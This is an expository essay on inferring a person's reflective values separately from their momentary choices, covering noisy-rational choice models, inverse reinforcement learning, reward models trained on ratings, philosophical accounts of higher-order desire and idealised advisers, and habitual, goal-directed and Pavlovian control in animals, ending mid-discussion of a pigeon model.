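# Inferring a person's reflective values separately from their momentary choices

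## From observed choices to inferred preferences

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a new price or tax, and engineers use it to build route planners, recommender systems and chatbots. Nearly all methods assume that people mostly choose what they want. This is often true, but people also smoke while trying to quit and put off work they care about, and those choices are a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection.

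Suppose a person eats a donut at 4 p.m. and says at 8 p.m. that they wish they hadn't. A system that observes both could infer that the person likes donuts and should be offered more, or that they would rather go without and the afternoon choice was a lapse. These two facts aren't enough to determine which inference is right, because the evening remark may express a settled view about health or only passing guilt after a heavy dinner.

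A *momentary choice* is what a person picks at a given time, whatever process produced it. A *reflective value* is what the person would endorse as worth pursuing after informed and unhurried consideration. Most existing methods use momentary choices as their data, and many of their techniques come from economics.

### Utility, reward and revealed preference

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The numbers have to put the outcomes in the right order and, for choices that involve risk, at the right distances from one another, but they need not measure pleasure. An observer can infer the numbers by assuming revealed preference, the idea that a person's choices show what they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces how machine learning researchers adopted this assumption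 from economics, often without arguing for it.

Most choices have consequences that arrive later, so the theory needs a way to add up outcomes over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the standard method in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function gives the immediate payoff of taking an action in a given situation. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later payoffs. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything expected to follow. If eating the donut brings a reward of 2 now and −1 one period later, and γ is 0.9, the value of eating it is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. Skipping it is worth 0, so a person with this reward function eats the donut, and doing so is not a mistake.

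This scheme is called exponential discounting because a reward *d* periods away counts for γ<sup>*d*</sup> times its size. Under it, the passage of time alone never changes which of two future rewards a person prefers, because each day of waiting shrinks both by the same factor. People do not behave this way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the textbook case of someone who would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, that person switches and takes the $100. An observer who relies on revealed preference will infer two contradictory preferences and have no rule for choosing between them.

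### The noisy-rational choice rule

Even without such reversals, nobody picks the same snack every day. Builders of preference models therefore let choices vary, and their usual device is the Boltzmann rule, named after a distribution in statistical mechanics. The probability of choosing an option *c* rises with the exponential of its utility:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

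The sum runs over all the options. The parameter β is the sensitivity, which many authors call the rationality parameter. If two options have utilities 1 and 0 and β is 2, the person picks the better option with probability e² / (e² + 1), which is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. With β at 0 the person picks at random, and with a very large β they pick the better option almost every time. Only the gap in utility matters, so utilities of 11 and 10 would give the same 88%.

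There are respectable arguments for the Boltzmann rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from the assumption that a person does well enough on average. Of all the choice patterns that meet this condition, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reach the same formula by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that the observer can't see everything that makes it best, such as the person's mood. The formula follows if these unseen factors vary independently from one occasion to the next and follow a particular distribution. The variation in a person's choices may therefore come from human error or from the observer's ignorance, but on both accounts it has no pattern beyond what the utilities already explain.

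An observer can apply the rule in reverse to infer utilities from choices. Suppose the person chooses between a donut and an apple on 100 afternoons and takes the donut on 88 of them. The natural logarithm of the odds, 88 to 12, is about 2, and dividing it by a sensitivity of β = 2 puts the donut about one unit of utility above the apple. With 95 donuts, the gap would be about 1.5. Choice frequencies give only differences in utility, not absolute levels, and the size of a difference depends on the assumed sensitivity. At β = 1, the 88 donuts would imply a gap of about 2.

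A high inferred utility for donuts therefore reflects little more than how often the person ate them. The calculation does not include what the person said at 8 p.m.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from a reward function that its designers wrote. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

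A typical algorithm starts with a guess at the reward function and computes how someone pursuing that reward would act, usually by applying the Boltzmann rule to the values of actions. It then compares this prediction with what the person did and adjusts the guess until the two match as closely as possible. Bayesian versions keep a range of candidate reward functions and raise the probability of those that make the observed actions likely.

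Inferring a reward from behaviour spares people from having to write it down, which is hard even for chores like cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. To their knowledge, it is the largest published use of the method. Route choice also suits the method because few drivers take a detour they later regret.

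Later work has relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour to one of approximately optimal behaviour, but seldom further. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider this assumption a major limitation, because a person who is learning a task acts badly at first for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Rawat and Rust also report relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

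### Preference models trained on pairwise ratings

A preference model scores options to predict or represent what a person prefers. The most widely used ones today help train language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give the marked answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

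In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues learned a reward function from human comparisons between short segments of behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, using both written demonstrations and rankings of the model's outputs. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

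The statistical core is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. With scores of 1 and 0 and β at 2, it again gives 88%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. It also cautions that the score reflects whatever aspects of an answer the raters relied on.

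Raters' choices may reflect the wrong aspects of an answer. A rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a false answer for sounding confident, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The usual formula for inferring preferences from choices has no term for either tendency. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a single fixed value for the rationality parameter β amounts to assuming that raters depart from their true preferences through uniform random noise. Inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann rule makes the same assumption about whole sequences of actions.

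### Random and systematic error

Assuming that departures from the best choice are random is harmless if they really are random and there is enough data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes a test on 300,000 comparisons with about a third of the labels flipped at random. The trend the theory predicts for clean labels still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The proposed explanation is that noisy labels require more samples to average out the noise.

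Habit and impulse produce a different kind of error because each tends to push choices in the same direction whenever the same circumstances return. A habit repeats behavior that past experience has reinforced, and an impulse responds to whatever is in front of the person.

Suppose the person choosing between the donut and the apple ranks the apple one unit higher on reflection. If their only errors are random slips, with a sensitivity of 2, they take the apple on about 88% of afternoons. An observer who knows the sensitivity can estimate the true gap with a standard error of about 0.15 after 100 afternoons and 0.015 after 10,000. If a craving also raises the pull of the donut by two units every day at 4 p.m., the person takes the donut on about 88% of afternoons, and the same calculation puts the donut one unit ahead. Going from 100 to 10,000 afternoons still cuts the standard error to a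 tenth, but the estimate remains two units off, so the extra data makes the wrong answer look more certain.

A model could predict a person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value. Evans and colleagues give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Steinhardt and Evans modelled a case of procrastination numerically, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. The standard model treats her choices as optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. Under this model, each idle day raises the probability that the task means little to her, and after six days the model assigns high probability to her not caring about it. When she then does the work, the model can account for the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour, and its estimate returns to roughly where it stood before the first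 day. A rival model that allows for Alice giving too much weight to the immediate unpleasantness of working never assigns high probability to her not caring.

A hypothesis can predict most of a person's choices and still be wrong about what they value. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. The hypothesis that this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time.

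One possible repair is to fit the sensitivity parameter, β, to each person instead of fixing it in advance. In simulations with biased feedback, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found some benefit from estimating β, but no value of β could always reproduce systematically biased behaviour. A craving, for example, shifts choices in a consistent direction, while β only controls how widely they scatter.

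A more promising approach is to model the bias itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared simulated people with various irrationalities and found that, when the observer knew which irrationality was at work, it sometimes hindered the inference of rewards and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed the inference far more than the irrationalities did. In one case, a short-sighted agent walked to a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann rule would infer that the nearby reward was nearly as good or better. Evans and colleagues simulated a diner who chose a donut shop two times out of three and a vegetarian cafe the other time. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe, while a model that did not allow for it inferred a preference for donuts.

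The error model does not have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found, in simulations and with real human demonstrations, that under certain conditions, small errors in a model of how people choose lead to only small errors in inferring what they want. This is a good reason to keep improving models of human choice. The finding is less reassuring when the error is large, such as when a model leaves out craving entirely.

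All of these repairs need someone to decide which behaviour counts as error. Horter and colleagues had a language model judge how likely each rating was to reflect a cognitive bias, then gave the suspect ratings less weight. They report that this worked even when biased ratings outnumbered sound ones by three to one. But their data came from problems with a correct answer, such as probability puzzles, and a choice between a donut and an apple has no agreed answer to check against. Choices alone cannot supply one, a point Armstrong and Mindermann made precise in a 2018 proof.

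*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents a dialogue among executives of an invented technology company who disagree about what to measure. One wants to measure what users do and also ask them, in the moment, what they most want to be doing. Another proposes measuring regret when users look back over their day. A third objects that regret is an imperfect guide, since a person might have regretted the alternative even more. The executives are arguing about which of a person's values count as the person's own. Anyone building a preference model has to answer that question, then find out what evidence beyond the choices themselves could reveal those values.

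## What makes a value reflective

A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Both desires are hers, so anyone building a preference model to serve her must have a rule for choosing between them. Philosophers have proposed several such rules, mostly while working on free will or the meaning of "good". The rules require a model to estimate different things, and for some people they give opposite answers.

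### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a certain first-order desire. For Frankfurt, the most important kind of second-order desire is the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

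A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without wanting to take it. He might even lock the drug away before the craving starts. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no volition that it should lead him to take the drug, so a model that treated his wanting to want the drug as endorsement of taking it would infer his values incorrectly.

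Frankfurt then describes three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, though it never does. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire should win, though he may reason carefully about how to get the next dose. Flanagan gives a real example of an unwilling addict in *What Is It Like to Be an Addict*, where he recalls sincerely telling his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, and then using again and again.

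A log of drug use would not be enough to tell these people apart. To apply Frankfurt's definition, a model would have to estimate which of their desires a person wants to act on. Evidence of this includes what the person says and any attempts to quit or to keep a craving alive.

### Valuing and wanting

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) argues that to value something is to judge it good or worth doing, which is different from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. By contrast, a man who chooses celibacy but still sees something good in sex counts giving it up as a loss. A model that adds up every urge as a utility would treat these two men alike.

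A model builder also can't classify wants by their objects, with donuts as temptations and apples as values, because a person can value enjoying a donut. Watson points out that a desire to eat can come from hunger, concern for nourishment or the pleasure of eating. People also value some activities partly because of the appetites involved, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced both hunger and meals.

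For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would articulate, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with factual beliefs, these values produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls the considerations that produce these judgements the valuational system, and those that actually move the person to act the motivational system. A model would need an estimate of each. Watson admits that it is hard to separate the two by observing behaviour, since valuing something includes being disposed to pursue it. Behaviour is still a check on professed values, because never feeling the slightest inclination to act on a value would count against a person's holding it.

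Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tried a related idea on survey data. In a consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality, 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, and 876 of them gave a written reason for at least one choice. Where someone's points suggested one value and their reasons another, the researchers gave priority to the reasons. This brought their estimates of participants' values closer to the judgements of human evaluators. That is encouraging, but the evaluators were reading other people's explanations, and a person can explain a choice fluently without having thought about it much.

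### What an idealised self would want

Frankfurt and Watson work mainly from attitudes that people already have. Other philosophers appeal to the attitudes people would have in better conditions.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Lewis (1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, in his account, is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with it as imagination allows. Lewis's theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, but people can still be wrong about their values because they may never have imagined the alternatives well enough. A model would therefore have to predict which desires a person would want to have once they grasped what an option was like, a response the person may never have had.

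In Peter Railton's 1986 account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person, acting as an adviser, would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's condition, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

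Smith (1989) sets a more demanding standard by analysing right action as what a person would desire to do after deliberating by valid principles of reason, which are the same for all rational creatures. Smith (2009) similarly holds that to judge something desirable is to believe that you would want it if you were in a state beyond rational criticism. Smith's adviser may therefore revise a person's ends, as well as correcting ignorance and poor means-end reasoning as Railton's does. Smith accepts that if no valid principles are shared by all rational creatures, judgements of rightness are all strictly false on this analysis, and he suggests that a relativistic version of the theory might replace them.

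For both philosophers, what matters is what a person's idealised self would advise them to do, which can differ from what that self would do. Smith later adapted Watson's example of a defeated squash player to show why. A fully rational loser would walk over and shake the winner's hand. The actual loser is so angry that he may hit the winner with his racquet if he gets that close, so his idealised self would advise him to leave the court. Likewise, the donut eater's idealised self could easily walk past the bakery, but might advise the actual person to take another street home. A model has to estimate what the idealised self would recommend for someone with the actual person's weaknesses.

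Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box B serves his volition better than doing as he asks. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from one missing fact to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together. The AI would act on those wishes where they cohere.

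Yudkowsky saw that extrapolation could go wrong and named three things to track. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, "muddle" is how much the wish contradicts itself, and "spread" is how unpredictable the outcome is. A model would have to estimate how everyone would develop and what they would agree on in the end. Nobody knows how to do this, and even Fred's case is easy only because Fred and his extrapolated self want the same diamond.

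### Hard cases

Every definition works well for the unwilling addict. He wants his desire to refrain to win, he presumably judges refraining worthwhile, and a better-informed version of him would presumably advise it. The definitions conflict over the willing addict. Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, even if somebody else deliberately made him an addict, but a version of him who knew what another ten years of the drug would be like might want him to stop.

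Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. Huck has grown up among slaveholders and believes he is helping to steal someone's property. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect his friend, and afterwards scolds himself for weakness. Jonathan Bennett brought the episode into philosophy in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which Huck acts on his sympathy.

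Huck's values apparently support giving Jim up to the slave hunters under Watson's definition, because Huck judges that, all things considered, he should do so. A model that learned this judgement and discounted his sympathy for Jim as an impulse would help return Jim to slavery. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves praise for not giving Jim up because he is responding to Jim's humanity, an excellent reason that he cannot put into words. If she is right, an impulse that a person doesn't endorse can be a better guide to what matters than their considered opinion.

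Defenders of the idealised definitions can reply that Huck has not reflected enough. If he better understood what slavery does to Jim, he might come to endorse his own sympathy. That is a plausible prediction about Huck's psychology, but a more hardened boy might learn all the facts and not change his mind. Bennett concludes that principles are worth having because sympathy can fail too, but that people should reconsider their principles when their sympathies conflict with them. A model builder could similarly treat a recurring conflict between impulse and judgement as a sign that the person's reflection is unfinished.

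The reverse problem arises when someone's circumstances have shaped the considered view itself. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made *adaptive preferences* a standard topic. These are wants that people adjust, without noticing, to what they can get. For example, a woman who grew up where girls may not study might think schooling would be pointless for her, and calmly stand by this when asked. Watson partly answers this problem by classing some attitudes as products of upbringing rather than values, such as an aversion to divorce that persists in someone who sees no justification for staying married. But his test is whether the attitude conflicts with the person's current judgement, and this woman's attitude does not.

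Frankfurt's account helps even less, because it does not restrict why a person forms a second-order volition. Railton's adviser would know what an education is like, which may be enough to change her view, but she still starts from motives that her upbringing formed. Lewis denies that his theory makes values depend on whatever dispositions we happen to have, though he concedes that it comes "too close for comfort".

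When a preference fits an unjust situation too neatly, it is better to test whether the person would keep it with real access to the alternatives than to overrule it. Overruling all such preferences would also overrule women who know the alternatives well and prefer a traditional life. In a paper proposing recommender systems built on large language models, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) include access to alternatives in their definition of considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. The richer set of options matters here because information about a school that a woman may not attend gives her little reason to want it.

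Finally, a person may think carefully about moving abroad on two quiet weekends and decide the first time to go and the second time to stay. If they had learned new facts by the second weekend, the change may be progress. If they hadn't, they may have no settled value on the question. Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition at all, and Watson allows that a person's standpoint may be partly indeterminate. A model that averaged the two answers would represent the person as mildly indifferent, which they were on neither weekend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utilities that take a range of values, or several values at once, as ways to represent incomplete preferences. Either would describe this person more accurately than a single score. It is also disputed whether stable preferences underlie choices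 at all.

### The regress

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order volitions are only more desires. They add to the desires already in conflict, and a person may care as little about them as a wanton does about first-order desires. If a second-order desire must be backed by a third-order one, the third-order desire must be backed by a fourth, and so on.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it amounts to declaring that the regress stops. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later articles take up a similar question about the higher-order elements themselves. Frankfurt's eventual answer was that a person identifies with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that nothing in them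 is pushing for a change.

In Watson's alternative, people usually start by asking which actions are worth doing. If they conclude that they should refrain from the drug, the same reasons lead them to want to act on their desire to refrain. They can disown any one of their principles, but only by relying on others that they keep. This explains why some values are the person's own, though those values may not be good, as Huck's judgement shows.

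The regress is less of a problem for a preference model than it looks, because the builder can check whether another round of reflection changes the answer. The person who at 8 p.m. regretted her afternoon donut might, after more thought, wish she fretted less about food. If so, the evening regret was a poor place to stop. If she keeps returning to the same view from different starting points, that view is a reasonable target for the model, even without proof that more reflection would never change it.

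### Better conditions and changed people

A person's reflective judgement depends on their state when they reflect. Watson observes that some desires temporarily change a person's judgement, so that the donut seems worthwhile while the craving lasts. Alcohol can do the same. People asked what they value will therefore give different answers at different times of day. The idealised definitions exclude these distortions by stipulating that the person reflects without them.

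Connie Rosati's objection to idealisation, as Murphy (1999) summarises it, is that learning enough to assess many possible ways of life would change a person so much that the resulting desires would have no authority over the original person. David Sobel raised a related worry in 1994 that living through one life, or vividly imagining it, can change how a person responds to the next, so the idealised adviser's verdict could depend on the order in which they sampled the lives.

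Railton can reply that the adviser's transformation is harmless, because the advice concerns the actual person's life. This answers the squash player example but not Rosati's question of why the actual person should listen. A more modest reply is to idealise only as far as the decision requires. Fred needs one fact about a box, and once he has it he will agree that he wanted box B. The person can recognise small corrections like this as improvements, and a builder can test them by supplying the missing fact and asking again, but checking becomes harder the further a model extrapolates.

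### The observer's own values

A more sceptical objection is that when observers say what someone "really" values, they are only saying what they themselves approve of. Readers who dislike slavery see Huck's true self in his sympathy for Jim, but they might not if they had lived in the society that raised him.

George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this tendency in three studies, reported in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In the first, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second repeated the effect and found that it depended on the observer's own moral values, so people with different values saw the same person's true self in different behaviour. In the third, the pattern held whether a belief or a feeling was responsible for the behaviour, so participants were not just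 treating considered beliefs, or gut feelings, as the authentic part of a person.

These experiments measure how observers attribute a true self, so they don't settle whether people have reflective values. Frankfurt's and Watson's definitions also depend on what the person endorses, not on what observers think. But the builders of a preference model rarely consult that person at length. They decide which choices look like lapses, and hired annotators, or a language model trained on other people's judgements, may label the data. Builders and annotators could mistake their own approval for the person's endorsement, and a language model could reproduce that mistake. One safeguard would be to have annotators with opposing politics label the same cases, and to distrust any "true" value that changes with the annotator.

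### A working definition

The opening definition, what a person would endorse as worth pursuing after informed and unhurried consideration, draws on each side of these disputes. "Worth pursuing" follows Watson, because a person can want to have a desire as a means to something else, as the doctor does. "Would endorse" follows Lewis and the adviser theorists, because people often haven't yet considered the matter. The definition does not require the value to be morally right, and it does not equate a person's values with whatever the brain's goal-directed system computes.

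It doesn't specify how much information the person needs. For the donut eater, that information might be the sugar content, a realistic sense of life with diabetes, or the experience of having given up sweets for a year. Each could change her answer, and the year without sweets would also change her.

It also leaves open how much time is needed. Ten minutes may be enough for a craving to pass, while the woman who was denied schooling may need years of wider opportunity before her view is good evidence of her values. A model that predicts what someone would think in a decade may be predicting the values of a future self they now disagree with.

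People may reflect alone, argue with a friend, pray, or answer a chatbot's questions, and these procedures can lead to different conclusions, so it matters who chooses the procedure. Letting each person choose respects their authority over their own life, but Huck Finn would have consulted the conscience his town gave him. A builder who imposes a different procedure has to defend it as better, and that defence will rest partly on the builder's own values.

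## Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed valuation

The person who regrets her afternoon donut could have come to buy it in several ways. She may have imagined eating it and judged it worth the price. She may have turned into the bakery because she does so every day at four. Or she may have smelled the donuts from the pavement and walked towards them. Her purchase record would look the same in each case, but the three processes go wrong in different circumstances, so a builder who could tell them apart would know better which choices to trust.

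Psychologists and neuroscientists call these processes goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian control. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on rats, pigeons and chicks. Researchers have also used the mathematics of reinforcement learning to describe all three as algorithms, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Planning from outcomes

A goal-directed system predicts the outcome of each action and judges how much that outcome is worth now. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call behaviour goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and the person or animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice.

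The algorithm needs an internal model of the world, which is why researchers call it model-based. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide this model into three parts. Transitions are the chances that an action leads from one situation to another. Outcomes are what the animal finds there, such as a particular food. Utilities are what each outcome is worth, given the animal's present hunger or thirst. For a single action *a*, the value is the utility of each possible outcome *o*, weighted by its probability:

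$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

If a lever delivers cheese nine times out of ten and cheese is worth 1 to a hungry rat, pressing is worth 0.9. Once the rat is full and cheese is worth only 0.2, pressing is worth 0.18. The rat doesn't need to press the lever again for this value to change.

When a reward takes several actions to reach, the goal-directed system has to search. It lists the actions available now, predicts where each would lead, and repeats this from each predicted state until every branch ends in an outcome. It then works backwards, keeping the best option at each fork. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) gives the example of someone whose partner asks them to buy toilet paper on the way home from work. The person can plan a new route without trying it out first.

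Rats store this kind of information too. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived the rats of salt and stopped delivering either liquid, the rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more. A single stored score for pressing would not explain this, because the rats did not need salt while they were learning.

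### Learning a value from prediction errors

A habitual system skips the search. It keeps a score for each action in each situation and compares the scores. Since it uses no model of the world, researchers call it model-free. After each action it adjusts the score:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

*Q* is the stored value, *r* is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference *r* − *Q* is the *prediction error*. A reward that is better than expected raises the stored value, a worse one lowers it, and a fully expected one leaves it unchanged.

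Suppose the stored value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and every press earns a reward of 1. The first press raises the value to 0.1. The next prediction error is 0.9, so the second press raises it to 0.19. After *n* presses the value is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.65 after ten presses and 0.96 after thirty. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* (Guitart-Masip, Talmi and Dolan, 2010) fitted this rule to people learning which pictures won or lost them money, and reported average learning rates from 0.11 to 0.29.

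Neuroscientists took a strong interest in the rule after Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons behave like a prediction error. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, 2017) explains how this finding led to the proposal that dopamine helps to train value predictions in the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives dense connections from these neurons.

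The rule records only the size of a reward. Dayan and Berridge (2014) describe model-free values as "free-floating" because they can become detached from any specific outcome. A stored value of 0.96 doesn't record whether the lever produced cheese or sugar water, so learning something new about cheese doesn't change it.

### The poisoned cheese

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan uses poisoned cheese to illustrate the problem in "Models of value and choice", a 2011 book chapter that Luke Muehlhauser quotes at length in his blog post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*. Suppose a rat has pressed a lever thirty times for cheese worth 1. An experimenter then poisons the cheese, and the rat discovers this away from the lever. Eating the cheese is now worth −1, and leaving the lever alone is worth 0.

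A rat that plans will look ahead to the cheese, value pressing at −1 and stop at once. A rat that relies on habit still has a stored value of 0.96 for pressing, so it presses and eats. The prediction error of −1.96 lowers the stored value to 0.76. The value is 0.04 after six bad meals and falls below zero after the seventh. With a learning rate of 0.29, three bad meals would be enough.

The delay is longer when the action is further from the reward. Many model-free methods adjust an action's value towards the stored value of the next step, not the final reward. Suppose the rat has to press the lever and then enter a food tray, and always eats what it finds there. With the same training and a learning rate of 0.1, the value of pressing the lever stays above zero until the sixteenth bad meal, because it can't fall far until the value of entering the tray has fallen.

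Outcome devaluation experiments test for this pattern. After training a rat, experimenters make the food less appealing by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat until it is full. They give the rat access to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about the results of pressing. Rats with moderate training press less than rats whose food kept its value. After extensive training, rats often press as much as before. O'Doherty and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment that found long training had a similar effect in people.

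In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan point out two exceptions. Rats that learn two different actions for two different foods still respond to devaluation after extensive training. Actions close to the reward, such as entering the food tray, also tend to stay sensitive, though the evidence for this is weaker. As a result, an animal sometimes performs the first action in a sequence and then omits the one that would get it the unwanted food. An observer relying on revealed preference would infer from the first action that the animal wanted the food, and from the omission that it didn't.

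Brain damage can remove one kind of control and leave the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, whereas rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, are insensitive even after moderate training. It is less clear that the habitual system uses the model-free algorithm. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that this pairing needs revision. A habit could be just a tendency to repeat what one has often done in the same situation, without any stored value. The rat would keep pressing for the poisoned cheese whether its habit was of this kind or model-free.

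### Built-in approach and withdrawal

Goal-directed and habitual systems can select almost any action an animal can perform, including pressing levers and pulling chains. A Pavlovian system has a small set of evolved responses, mainly approaching things that predict reward and withdrawing from things that predict harm. The animal learns from experience which cues predict food, but it does not have to learn to approach them.

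Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, tested whether chicks approach a signal for food or water only if approaching has been rewarded before. They force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds never had the chance to walk up to food or peck at it. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but they did not do this when the key signalled sand.

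The built-in tendency to approach food is usually useful, but an experimenter can arrange for it to fail. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup that moved when they did. For half of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that started 10 cm from the cup and walked 10 cm towards it would end up 20 cm from it, while a chick that walked 10 cm the other way would end up beside it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it.

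The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days. Those in the reversed runway reached the food within the one-minute limit on 22% of trials when their whole visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 35% when only the cup moved. The other chicks succeeded on 94% and 99% of trials, respectively. In later trials with a stationary cup, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks could walk to food and wanted it.

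Dayan interprets this as Pavlovian approach. Hershberger's own explanation is that a chick continually corrects the distance it sees between itself and the food, and that reversing the visual feedback makes each correction increase the error. In both explanations, the approach is automatic, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the chicks would have learned to walk away from the food to reach it with more practice.

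An experiment with pigeons isolates the Pavlovian response better. Experimenters light a key shortly before food arrives, but withhold the food whenever the pigeon pecks the key. Pigeons peck it anyway, though less than they otherwise would, and lose food as a result. Pecking never produces food in this arrangement, so the pigeons can't have learned to peck by being rewarded for it.

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model the pigeon's behaviour as a competition between what it has learned about its actions and a built-in pull towards the key. The probability of holding back is

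$$P(\text{hold back}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_G)\, -\, \omega v]}}$$

Here *q*<sub>N</sub> is the learned value of not pecking, which approaches 1, and *q*<sub>G</sub> is the learned value of pecking, which stays at 0. The average reward that the lit key predicts is *v*. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull, and μ has the same function as the sensitivity β in the Boltzmann rule.

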